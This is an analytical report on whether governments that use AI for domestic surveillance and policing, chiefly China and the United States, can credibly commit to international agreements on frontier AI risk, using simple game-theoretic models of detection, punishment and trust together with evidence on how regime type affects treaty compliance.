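# Whether states that use AI for domestic control can credibly commit to agreements on frontier AI risk

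## The question, the two positions and the states concerned

In September 2026 the presidents of China and the United States agreed that their governments would open a standing dialogue about advanced AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the dialogue as its seventh item, which also provides for a channel on which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

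Critics object that the Chinese government uses AI to censor and watch its own people. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, argue that even the phrase "AI safety" refers to the safety of the state in China. On that view, people should worry if Beijing promises to make AI safe.

The factual question is whether a government's use of AI to control its own population makes its promises about the most dangerous AI less believable or harder to check.

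In this report, a domestic control use is any use of AI by a government to monitor, censor, predict or restrict the behaviour of people under its rule. The definition is deliberately wide because the same camera is often used to find both fugitives and protesters. A frontier risk agreement is an international commitment meant to prevent catastrophe from the most capable AI systems, such as people losing control of one or someone using one for mass killing. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will serve the promiser's interests when the time comes. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

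### A ladder of agreements

Agreements on frontier AI can ask for very little or a great deal, and the trust they need varies just as widely.

The least demanding commitment is the incident channel, a direct line on which the two governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. The channel requires only that the government receiving a warning believe it is not a trick, and that the government giving it believe that admitting a problem won't give the other side an advantage. Its weakness is that silence does not show whether nothing has happened or someone is hiding an incident.

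At the next level of cooperation, governments share how they test models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American experts can judge the quality of a Chinese testing manual by reading it, but they cannot tell from the manual whether anyone in China applies it.

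Ten days later Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise sounds weightier than swapping test methods, but it is much harder to check because satellites cannot detect an officer's approval of a strike. A declared rule of conduct like this one can fall anywhere on the ladder, depending on how much the other side intends to rely on it.

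The most demanding agreement would be a monitored limit on training. Governments would promise not to train systems above a certain size, or to do so only with agreed safeguards, and would accept checks. The natural thing to limit is compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, which can be measured in operations or specialised chips. A state can do some of the checking without the other side's help by national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other technical intelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the chips inside are working on, so a serious limit would probably need inspectors or records from the machines themselves.

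How intrusive those checks would have to be depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one, which is hard with AI chips. Integration is how widely the technology is used in other military, police and civilian activity that an inspection would also expose. If a data centre both trains models and processes police video, inspectors checking the training could also learn about the police work, which gives the state a reason to keep them out.

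The two governments have announced nothing close to a monitored limit. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

The ladder matters because misplaced trust does more damage at each higher step. If the other side cheats on the incident channel, a government misses a warning that it would not have received without the agreement either. If the other side cheats on a training limit, the government that kept its word may have given up its lead in the technology both sides care most about. It is therefore quite possible that using AI for domestic control makes no difference to a state's credibility at the lowest step and a large difference at the highest, which is reason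 to doubt any simple yes or no answer to the question.

### Separability, linkage and conditionality

The separability thesis is the claim that a state's use of AI for domestic control has no important bearing on whether its commitments on frontier AI risk can be believed and checked. The thesis is appealing because fear of catastrophe doesn't depend on liberal values. A leader who censors chat groups has the same reason as anyone else to fear an AI system that escapes human control, or a pandemic caused by a homemade pathogen. He may have more reason to fear the AI system, because a ruler who tolerates no rival centre of power at home is unlikely to accept an AI as one. The United States also signed arms control treaties with the Soviet government while that government was jailing dissidents.

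The linkage thesis is the claim that using AI for domestic control affects whether a state's commitments on frontier AI risk can be believed or checked. A government that has silenced its press and courts may face lower audience costs, meaning the penalty that voters or other members of the elite impose on a leader who goes back on a public commitment. Habits of secrecy may hide a breach. Police systems may be housed in the same buildings that inspectors need to enter, and officials who equate danger with dissent may sign a text about "AI risk" and mean something else by the term. None of these reasons assumes that repressive rulers are dishonest by temperament.

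Domestic control could also make a state's promise of restraint more believable in one respect, which supporters of the linkage thesis don't always notice. A state that can order its technology companies to delete a post within seconds can presumably order them to stop a training run.

Conditionality is the negotiating policy of making an agreement depend on changes in the other state's domestic conduct. Separability and linkage are claims about how the world works, and neither settles what negotiators should demand. Someone who thinks Chinese surveillance makes inspections much harder may still oppose raising it in negotiations, believing that the demand would prevent an agreement and leave the surveillance in place. Others may want to raise it even if they think it has no bearing on compliance, because frontier talks are a rare source of leverage and the people under surveillance matter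 in their own right. Much of the public argument conflates "we can't trust them" with "we shouldn't deal with them until they change," though the two claims need separate support.

### China: police, courts and prisons

Assessing this question requires knowing how states use AI for domestic control. The most detailed recent account for China is the December 2025 ASPI report, in which Ryan and colleagues examined the use of AI at every stage of a criminal case. They drew on publicly available Chinese-language state media, police announcements, official social media posts and procurement documents. The procurement documents are useful because buyers have to specify what they want the system to do.

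Policing shows both the scale and the mixture of purposes. The Pudong district of Shanghai runs a "City Brain", a control centre that tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and illegal waste dumping. Western media reported in 2021 that it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district asked for software that would spot illegally parked vehicles and also "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". It did not specify what kind of crowd should trigger an alarm. The vendor was Baidu, which also makes the Ernie language models. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model from another Chinese company, to its own City Brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One county bureau in Gansu province said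 its system could analyse suspects' movements. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at an early stage in these systems, where its main value is probably in making sense of large amounts of data quickly.

China's Supreme People's Court ordered all courts in 2022 to develop a competent AI system by 2025, but said that AI would never make the rulings. Shanghai had already launched its "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek, in 2019. The system combines data from police, prosecutors and judges, checks evidence and rates how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access and data from 2018 to 2021 found that decisions on arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the resulting recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, algorithm or accuracy figures behind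 it.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. If their model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. This reverses the usual expectation that a human checks the machine. iFlyTek's language model, Spark, was in use in 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts, by October 2024.

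State media claimed in August 2023 that China had more than 100 "smart prisons", which track inmates continuously with cameras and sensors. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry so that a psychologist can step in. The prison administration of Fujian province said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of criminals from their communications, family background and risk reports, along with models to predict how they will develop.

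Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that officials and vendors both gain from exaggerating, and that some of the capabilities may be "marketing and propaganda". They did not try to test the claims in detail. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the work, which may have influenced the choice of cases but does not make the tender documents any less real. The evidence is strong on what Chinese officials want and have bought, but much weaker on how well it works. On the justice system, Ryan and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that AI has made existing threats greater but has not clearly created new ones.

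In this account, the police and prisons are among the customers of Baidu and DeepSeek, which make general-purpose models, and there is no separate police AI sector. Someone who favours linkage will conclude that a limit on Chinese AI developers would directly affect the security services. The other side can reply that a prison in Fujian runs a finished model, which takes far less compute than training a new one, so a cap on future training would not take that model away.

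### The United States

American agencies also use AI on people in the United States, most clearly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports people, gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. Later that year the agency's officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to check faces on the street against government databases. Several American jurisdictions have also used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ryan and colleagues cite the finding that its scores showed serious racial disparities.

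Ryan and colleagues distinguish the two countries by intent. In liberal systems, they argue, the harm usually comes from neglect or weak oversight, while in China the government designs it in. This distinction works reasonably well for COMPAS but badly for immigration enforcement, whose purpose is to restrict people's movement. There the better contrast is in who can object, as an American company did in 2026.

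Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to let the military use Claude in war, but not to spy on Americans en masse or to kill without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position and that no credible threat supported it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

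Anthropic won a narrower order than the headlines suggested. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the order permanently blocks the challenged measures, which had told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. The Pentagon can still drop Claude and buy from a supplier with fewer scruples. The ruling therefore protects a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance, but leaves limits on the surveillance itself to other laws.

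The dispute also does not prove that the Pentagon planned to use language models against Americans. A department can refuse to let a vendor write its rules without wanting to do what the vendor forbids. Still, a Chinese analyst would notice that the American government refused a contractual limit on domestic surveillance and then punished the company that asked for it. American analysts draw much the same inference from Chinese procurement documents. The difference is that Anthropic could refuse in public, go to court and win, whereas Ryan and colleagues describe a Chinese system in which the party directs the police, prosecutors and courts, leaving almost no room for judicial independence.

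### How many states the question covers

Several states besides China and the United States use AI in policing or in their courts. Moscow's metro used face recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man demonstration in 2019, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his right to privacy. Iran put up AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, recounts both cases. Ryan and colleagues mention milder examples: Brazil's courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs to cope with their caseload, Malaysia is extending an AI sentencing adviser from two states to the whole country, and the United Arab Emirates was reportedly piloting AI case analysis in early 2025. They add that no other country appears to have gone nearly as far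 as China in using AI in its courts.

The best-known cross-country count is Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2019. He found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Wealth probably explains much of the gap, since rich countries can afford the equipment. Feldstein did not try to separate lawful policing from abuse. The count is also seven years old, and the number today is very likely higher.

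Even so, it rules out one simple version of the linkage thesis. If any use of AI for domestic control made a state unable to commit credibly on frontier AI, both the United States and China would be disqualified, and no agreement worth having would be possible. A useful version of the thesis needs to specify which uses matter, on what scale and under what kind of oversight.

### Why prediction disappoints the rulers who buy it

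Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI cannot give rulers near-perfect control, even in principle, at least through systems meant to pick out future troublemakers from a whole population. This bears on the common worry that a repressive government will never accept limits on making AI stronger because AI promises that control.

They argue that any such system needs a cut-off, a score above which it marks a person as a risk. Lowering the cut-off catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and the rarity of serious opponents makes it severe. In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will find nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag one per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is genuine.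 In a country of 1.4 billion, the same error rate would flag 14 million innocent people.

Better technology improves these numbers less than one might expect. A system with a tenth of the errors, at 99.9 per cent accuracy, would still flag about 1,000 innocent people alongside the ten real threats. For even half the alarms to be genuine, it could wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 innocent people. Officials can reach that rate by raising the cut-off for an alarm, but the system will then miss some of the ten threats.

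Even a much better model would face two further problems. People who know what the system looks for change their behaviour, for example by leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang, so training data from a month ago becomes outdated. Local officials also falsify the figures the model learns from, under-reporting when the central government wants calm and inflating the numbers when it wants vigilance.

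China's pandemic health codes show what happens when errors pile up. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and red could mean confinement at home. Many people's codes turned red without explanation or any workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Demonstrations broke out in several cities that November, and on 7 December the government abruptly dropped most restrictions, while police pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden release "threshold whiplash". The term fits the case well, though lockdowns lasting nearly three years would surely have caused anger with or without an algorithm.

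The arithmetic is sound, but whether it creates a dilemma depends on how much a ruler minds false alarms, and some rulers mind very little. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the police platform in Xinjiang wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that officers had orders to follow it without question. A list of 10,000 names drawn from a million also helps a police force that has the staff to work through it. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI does well at narrower jobs, such as confirming the identity of a known suspect or filtering posts with predictable cues.

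The worry about limits is partly right. Stronger models would do little to fix population-wide prediction, so a government that understood this would lose less by accepting a cap on training than outsiders assume. But the cap would deny censors improvements they want. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese platforms still employ human reviewers because their software misses satire and coded speech, and better models will probably reduce that need.

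## When a promise to limit dangerous AI is believable

A government may keep an agreement even when it wants something the agreement forbids. Chinese censors want better language models, which gives their government a reason to cheat on a training cap, but whether it would cheat also depends on whether others would notice and how they would respond.

Ordinary contracts solve this problem with courts. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no reason to believe it would repay them. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but he could break that promise once free, and the two may find no way to make it binding.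 Governments are more like the kidnapper and prisoner than the company, because no court can make China or the United States stop a training run.

They have to rely on incentives instead, and a small model can show how those work. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them for a real government.

### When keeping the promise pays

Call g the gain from breaking the agreement and getting away with it, compared with keeping it. Call p the chance that the other side catches the breach in time to do something about it, and L the loss that follows. L counts everything the cheat loses when the other side responds, including whatever part of g it has to give back. On average, cheating brings in g and costs p × L, so a government keeps the agreement when

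g ≤ p × L

Suppose g is 3 and L is 10. Then p must be at least 0.3 to deter cheating. If p is 0.4, the expected loss is 4, which exceeds the gain from cheating. If secrecy cuts p to 0.2, the expected loss drops to 2 and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the government's motives haven't changed. The other side could deter cheating again by raising L to 15, provided it could impose so severe a punishment and the government expected it to do so.

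Discussions of AI agreements tend to focus on the probability of detecting a violation (p) and neglect what the violator loses if caught (L). Ikle (1960) made the same complaint about nuclear talks in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection deters nobody who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He examined four kinds of consequence: world opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may retaliate politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take military measures that go further. For a limit on AI training, restoration would mean that the injured country starts training again.

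That alone can be enough, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows with a model of two countries that pause frontier AI development. In its example, a country values the pause at 2.5, a secret advance that its rival never answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. The gain from undetected cheating, g, is then 0.7. If the rival catches the cheating and restarts development, the country's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, so the loss, L, is 2.2. Dividing g by L gives a required chance of detection, p, of about 0.32, which matches Gan's figure. Inspectors who catch only one breach in three could still make cheating not worth the risk.

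But they would still miss two breaches in three. A government that misjudged the odds, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, would probably break the agreement undetected. Cutting its chance of escaping detection to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating. The example shows that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain, but Gan says he invented the payoffs, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for any real treaty.

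Governments can also raise p by investing in verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a facility that both sides had verified, where they could run computations without exposing private data. Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

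### When the partner should join

The other government can't see g, p and L the way its counterpart sees them. It has to work from q, its estimate of the probability that the counterpart will comply. Let B be the benefit to it if both sides hold back, and H the harm it suffers if it holds back while the other cheats, both measured against having no agreement. Joining is worth q × B − (1 − q) × H on average, which is zero or better when

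q ≥ H / (B + H)

With B = 9 and H = 11, the threshold is 11/20, or 0.55, so the partner has to think compliance is somewhat more likely than not. If the agreement required a much bigger sacrifice and H rose to 36, the threshold would be 0.8.

The benefit leaders see in mutual restraint depends on how much they fear a catastrophe. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make Cold War leaders feel the danger of having no nuclear agreement, and that nothing comparable has happened since. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely will see little benefit in restraint, so it will sign an agreement only if it trusts its partner a great deal.

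*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. If both states are afraid enough of losing control of it, each pauses whatever the other does, and trust hardly matters. If both fear it too little, they race, even though they may know that the race will probably end badly. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Trust decides the outcome in the remaining case, where both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each is afraid of pausing alone.

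Two governments in that position can't rely on talk alone, because neither can be sure the other shares its preferences, and a state planning to cheat would make the same speeches about common dangers. Talk could be enough if coordination were their only problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasonably finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome in that case.

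Fearon also describes a different obstacle, which remains even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. A state whose power is about to grow can't bind itself not to use that power later, so its rival may refuse a deal today without thinking the rising state especially wicked. The rising state's reason to break its word comes from its situation. Evidence about a government's character, such as how it treats its dissidents, can therefore improve an estimate of q, but it can't make a deal credible if almost any government would gain by breaking it.

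### What surveillance at home does to the estimate

Suppose the partner starts with q at 0.6 and then takes into account that the other government uses AI to control its own population. Imagine 100 governments that look alike to the partner, of which 60 would comply and 40 would cheat. If 90 per cent of the cheats use AI this way, that makes 36 cheats. If 60 per cent of the compliers do, that makes 36 compliers. A government in this group is as likely to cheat as to comply, so q falls to 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the same calculation in one line:

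(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5

The threshold was 0.55, so the deal fails.

If compliers instead use AI for domestic control as often as cheats do, at 90 per cent, the group contains 54 compliers and 36 cheats, q stays at 0.6 and the deal goes through. The surveillance may be as bad as before, but it doesn't help anyone tell the two kinds of government apart. With cheats at 90 per cent, the deal fails only if fewer than about 73 per cent of compliers use AI this way.

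Feldstein's 2019 count found AI surveillance in a larger share of advanced democracies than of closed autocracies. This is a problem for the simple claim that using AI for domestic control makes a state's promises less believable. Whether a state uses AI surveillance is probably a very poor guide to whether it keeps its agreements. Whether it uses AI to pick people for detention and gives them no way to appeal might be a better guide, but only the record of whether repressive governments break agreements more often can settle that. A Chinese official estimating whether Washington would comply needs the same kind of comparison and has no better data.

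The result also depends on the partner's starting estimate. If the partner had started at 0.8, the same evidence would have lowered q only to about 0.73, well above the threshold. Evidence of this strength makes a deal fail only if q started just above the threshold.

The partner would learn more from a state's restraint at home than from its surveillance. Of the original 100 governments, 24 compliers and only 4 cheats don't use AI for domestic control, so a government in that group has about an 86 per cent chance of being a complier. This suggests that a state could earn trust by giving up some of its surveillance. Kydd (2000) explains in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such gestures work only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. If both kinds of state would make a gesture equally readily, the partner learns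 nothing from it. Dismantling a police database may not pass this test, because a ruler who means to honour a training limit may be just as afraid of protests as one who means to break it.

Foreign governments have sometimes grown more trusting of a state after it liberalized at home. Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and eased emigration for Soviet Jews in the mid-1980s, and Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more. But American officials also warmed to Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1958 after he cracked down on Egyptian Communists. The officials seem to have cared more about which side the policy put him on in the Cold War than about how liberal it was.

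The value of q depends on p, because the compliers in this example are the governments for which g is no more than p × L. If inspections raise p so far that hardly any government would profit from cheating, q should approach 1 whatever the partner thinks of the other side's police. Someone who lowers q because surveillance states are secretive, and then lowers p for the same reason, has therefore counted the same evidence twice.

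### Which number each argument moves

The arguments about domestic control become easier to compare once each has a term attached to it.

| Supposed effect of domestic control uses | Term it would move |
|---|---|
| Police and censors want stronger models | g rises |
| Habits of secrecy hide a breach | p falls |
| Inspectors can't enter data centres that also serve the police | p falls |
| Leaders pay little at home for breaking their word | L falls |
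| The government has a firm grip on its AI companies | q rises, since a company is less likely to break the rules on its own; p may fall, since its staff are less likely to speak out |
| The two governments mean different things by "AI risk" | B and q fall, since the other side may keep a promise that its partner did not think it was getting |
| Repression reveals bad intentions | q falls, if cheats repress more often than compliers |
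| The partner demands reforms at home as a condition | g rises, since keeping the agreement now costs the government more |

Any of these effects could be real without changing whether cheating is worthwhile. If g is 3 and L is 10, cheating remains a bad choice by a wide margin even when secrecy lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7. The separability thesis depends on whether domestic control pushes a state across one of the thresholds. The same amount of secrecy might do so under a training limit but not under an agreement to swap testing manuals.

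### A lead too large to punish

The compliance condition assumes that someone will still be able to impose L. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show how this assumption can fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating because the cheater can expect to be punished later, but here the victim would be dead and unable to punish him.

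The general version concerns the advantage of striking first. If attacking, rather than waiting for the other side to attack, raises a state's chance of winning a war by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured on the same scale, no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing. Fearon doubts that real wars often begin this way. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often reduces the range of workable deals than eliminates it.

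A secret advance in AI could resemble the shot in the back if it gave the cheat a lead big enough to disarm its rival or dictate terms to it. L would then be close to zero for any cheat that reached the lead before the other side responded. So p has to mean the chance of catching a breach in time for the other side to respond.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it cheats at the start of a pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same. A secret programme that starts 24 months in therefore has far more computing power and catches up in 5.74 months. Monitoring that would catch 32 per cent of breaches in time at the start would by then catch about 17 per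 cent. The countries could pay for more monitoring, but in Gan's example they stop finding it worthwhile after 18.9 months.

Rivals that are nearly equal have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are level and overtaking the other's best model is enough to be decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter a breach. Roussel and colleagues reach a compatible result using a different method. They find that the pressure to race is greatest near parity and that a stable pause is easier to achieve when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

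Detecting a breach in time deters it only if the injured country would respond, and restarting the race is dangerous for that country as well. When Gan replaces his mild assumptions with a scenario in which racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Its threat is then not believable, and monitoring can't help. The threat becomes believable again after about six months of safety research, once a race looks survivable. The fear that leads governments to negotiate also makes them reluctant to enforce what they sign, which is a problem for people who hope that fear will hold an agreement together. Lesser punishments, such as trade sanctions, would avoid this problem, but Gan's game doesn't include them.

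*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a state's chance of winning the race. If hardware could confirm compliance almost in real time, a state that cheated would have to turn its advantage into a decisive act extremely fast, perhaps within hours, and few plausible advances would be that quick.

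Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models. But once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace, so the leader still reaches AI that outclasses human experts first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use it while it lasts. If it can, the temptation to cheat doesn't depend on how the follower treats its own citizens, and a democracy in the same position would have to explain why its promise deserved more belief.

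### What the model leaves out

In the model, an agreement is a single bet, but governments usually expect to deal with each other again. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of future ones. He imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each payment shows that the payer understands the value of trust. Starting US-China cooperation with incident warnings and testing methods follows the same logic. In the model, the prospect of further deals adds to L. But a government planning to break a major promise also has every reason to keep the minor ones first.

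Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less of a protection against punishment. Let f be the chance that the other side wrongly accuses and punishes a government that has complied. A compliant government then loses f × L on average, and the condition becomes g ≤ (p − f) × L. With p at 0.4, g at 3 and L at 10, a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent is enough to make cheating the better option. Gan's game excludes false alarms by assuming that every finding is true. A company might also break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the punishment would then fall on leaders who never chose to cheat.

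Agreements often have to rely on a measurable stand-in for what matters, which makes such errors more likely. In Schelling's example, a man buying votes in a secret ballot can't see how anyone voted, so he may have to make payment depend on whether his candidate wins. "Dangerous AI" is also hard to observe, so negotiators would probably limit the number of chips or the size of a training run instead. Any such limit will block some harmless projects and allow some dangerous ones.

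p is not really a fixed number either. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed agreements with no outside enforcer and found several paradoxes, including that states use verification technology less often when it is better. This is probably because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so its partner has less reason to check.

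Some promises, such as a promise to report AI incidents, easily meet the compliance condition. If a government gains only 0.5 by hiding an incident and L stays at 10, a 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. In practice the gain may be somewhat larger, since a warning can embarrass the government that sends it or show a rival what its models can do. The harm to the partner is also small. With B at 9 and H at 1, the partner should join if it puts the chance of compliance at 0.1 or more, so the estimate of 0.5 that was too low for the training limit would be more than enough here.

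## Whether repressive governments break agreements more often

Domestic surveillance is a reason to distrust a government's promises only if repressive governments break agreements more often than others. The percentages in the example with 100 governments were illustrative, and the real record is less clear-cut.

There are two common reasons to expect repressive governments to break agreements more often. The first is that officials who ignore their own constitution when it gets in their way, as China's do with its guarantees of free speech and assembly, may well treat a foreign treaty the same way. The second is that an elected leader who breaks a popular agreement can lose votes, allies or a court case, while a ruler who faces no voters and whose judges obey him can apparently break one without consequences.

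If character explains why governments break agreements, repressive governments should have worse records almost everywhere. But if impunity explains it, a repressive government should keep agreements about as well as a democracy when the leader's colleagues can remove him.

### Who can punish a dictator

Fearon proposed in 1994 that audience costs at home make a leader's public threats believable abroad. For years scholars assumed this gave democracies an advantage, because voters can remove a leader at little risk to themselves.

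But a dictator's colleagues can sometimes oust him. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the KGB, the secret police. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs after he fell. Under Stalin, who controlled the secret police himself, anyone who suggested such a plot would have risked his life.

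The difference depends on whether members of the elite can safely discuss removing the leader, whether they would survive his fall, and whether foreigners can see that he is at risk. Ruling parties and military juntas often meet these conditions, but personalist regimes, in which one man controls the security services and hands out the top jobs, usually don't.

The record of military threats between 1946 and 1999 fits this account. If a government believes a threat, it should be less likely to answer with a military move of its own. Targets did resist democracies less often than they resisted non-democracies as a group. The advantage disappears once the non-democracies are separated by type, with allowance for relative power, geography, alliances and the issue in dispute:

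| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | about 44% |
| Personalist regime | about 48% |

The gap between 27 and 48 per cent is large, but the figure for military regimes is too imprecise to distinguish from the one for democracies. Leaders chose to enter the 1,582 disputes in the sample, and those who expected to back down would often have stayed out. Targets may also have resisted personalist rulers because they thought those rulers had less to gain from a war.

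A larger problem is that these were threats, whereas a frontier risk agreement is a promise. Everyone can see when a leader backs down from a public threat. But if he orders a secret training run, only a few colleagues will know, and they may approve. Audience costs should therefore be most effective at preventing open breaches of promises that the audience wanted kept, and should do very little to prevent hidden cheating.

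Leaders who face high audience costs do not necessarily behave better. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the effect of each country's audience costs within pairs of countries. In 75 per cent of cases, raising one country's costs made its opponent concede more often. But higher costs also gave countries more reason to start disputes, contrary to most earlier findings.

Leaders can also adjust how much their audience constrains them. In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, a review of recent research, Hyde and Saunders (2020) argue that each political system sets a default level of constraint, usually higher in democracies, which leaders can then raise or lower. An autocrat could publicise a promise so widely that breaking it would embarrass him, and a president could keep an agreement away from the legislature so that fewer people have a stake in it. Hyde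 and Saunders think the type of government still matters, because the difficulty and risk of making these adjustments differ between autocrats and democratic leaders. They find it puzzling that autocrats don't constrain themselves more often.

Their framework is useful for judging an AI agreement because it focuses on what a leader has done about that particular promise. If Xi Jinping had a training limit written into Chinese law and praised it repeatedly in the party press, abandoning it would probably do him more political damage than abandoning a line in a summit communiqué. He would still face less resistance than an American president who had won a Senate vote for the same limit.

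### The record on treaties

Evidence about compliance is thinner than evidence about threats, but it points in a similar direction. In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) modelled signing and compliance together, because a government that expects to break an agreement may sign it anyway, and its partner may anticipate this. She found that the credibility advantage earlier researchers had attributed to democracies may have come from treating all autocracies as one group. Party-based regimes dominated by one person, a type she calls "bossism", were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

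Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found in 2014 that autocracies with stronger institutions tended to cooperate with other states, while those with weaker institutions did not. Cooperation is a broader outcome than compliance, so their result supports Chyzh's only indirectly.

Beth Simmons found that democracies complied with the rules of the International Monetary Fund less than autocracies did. A government that has to win elections may be more tempted to break a monetary rule when keeping it would hurt voters. This is a problem for the argument from impunity, which assumes that voters want their leaders to keep international promises.

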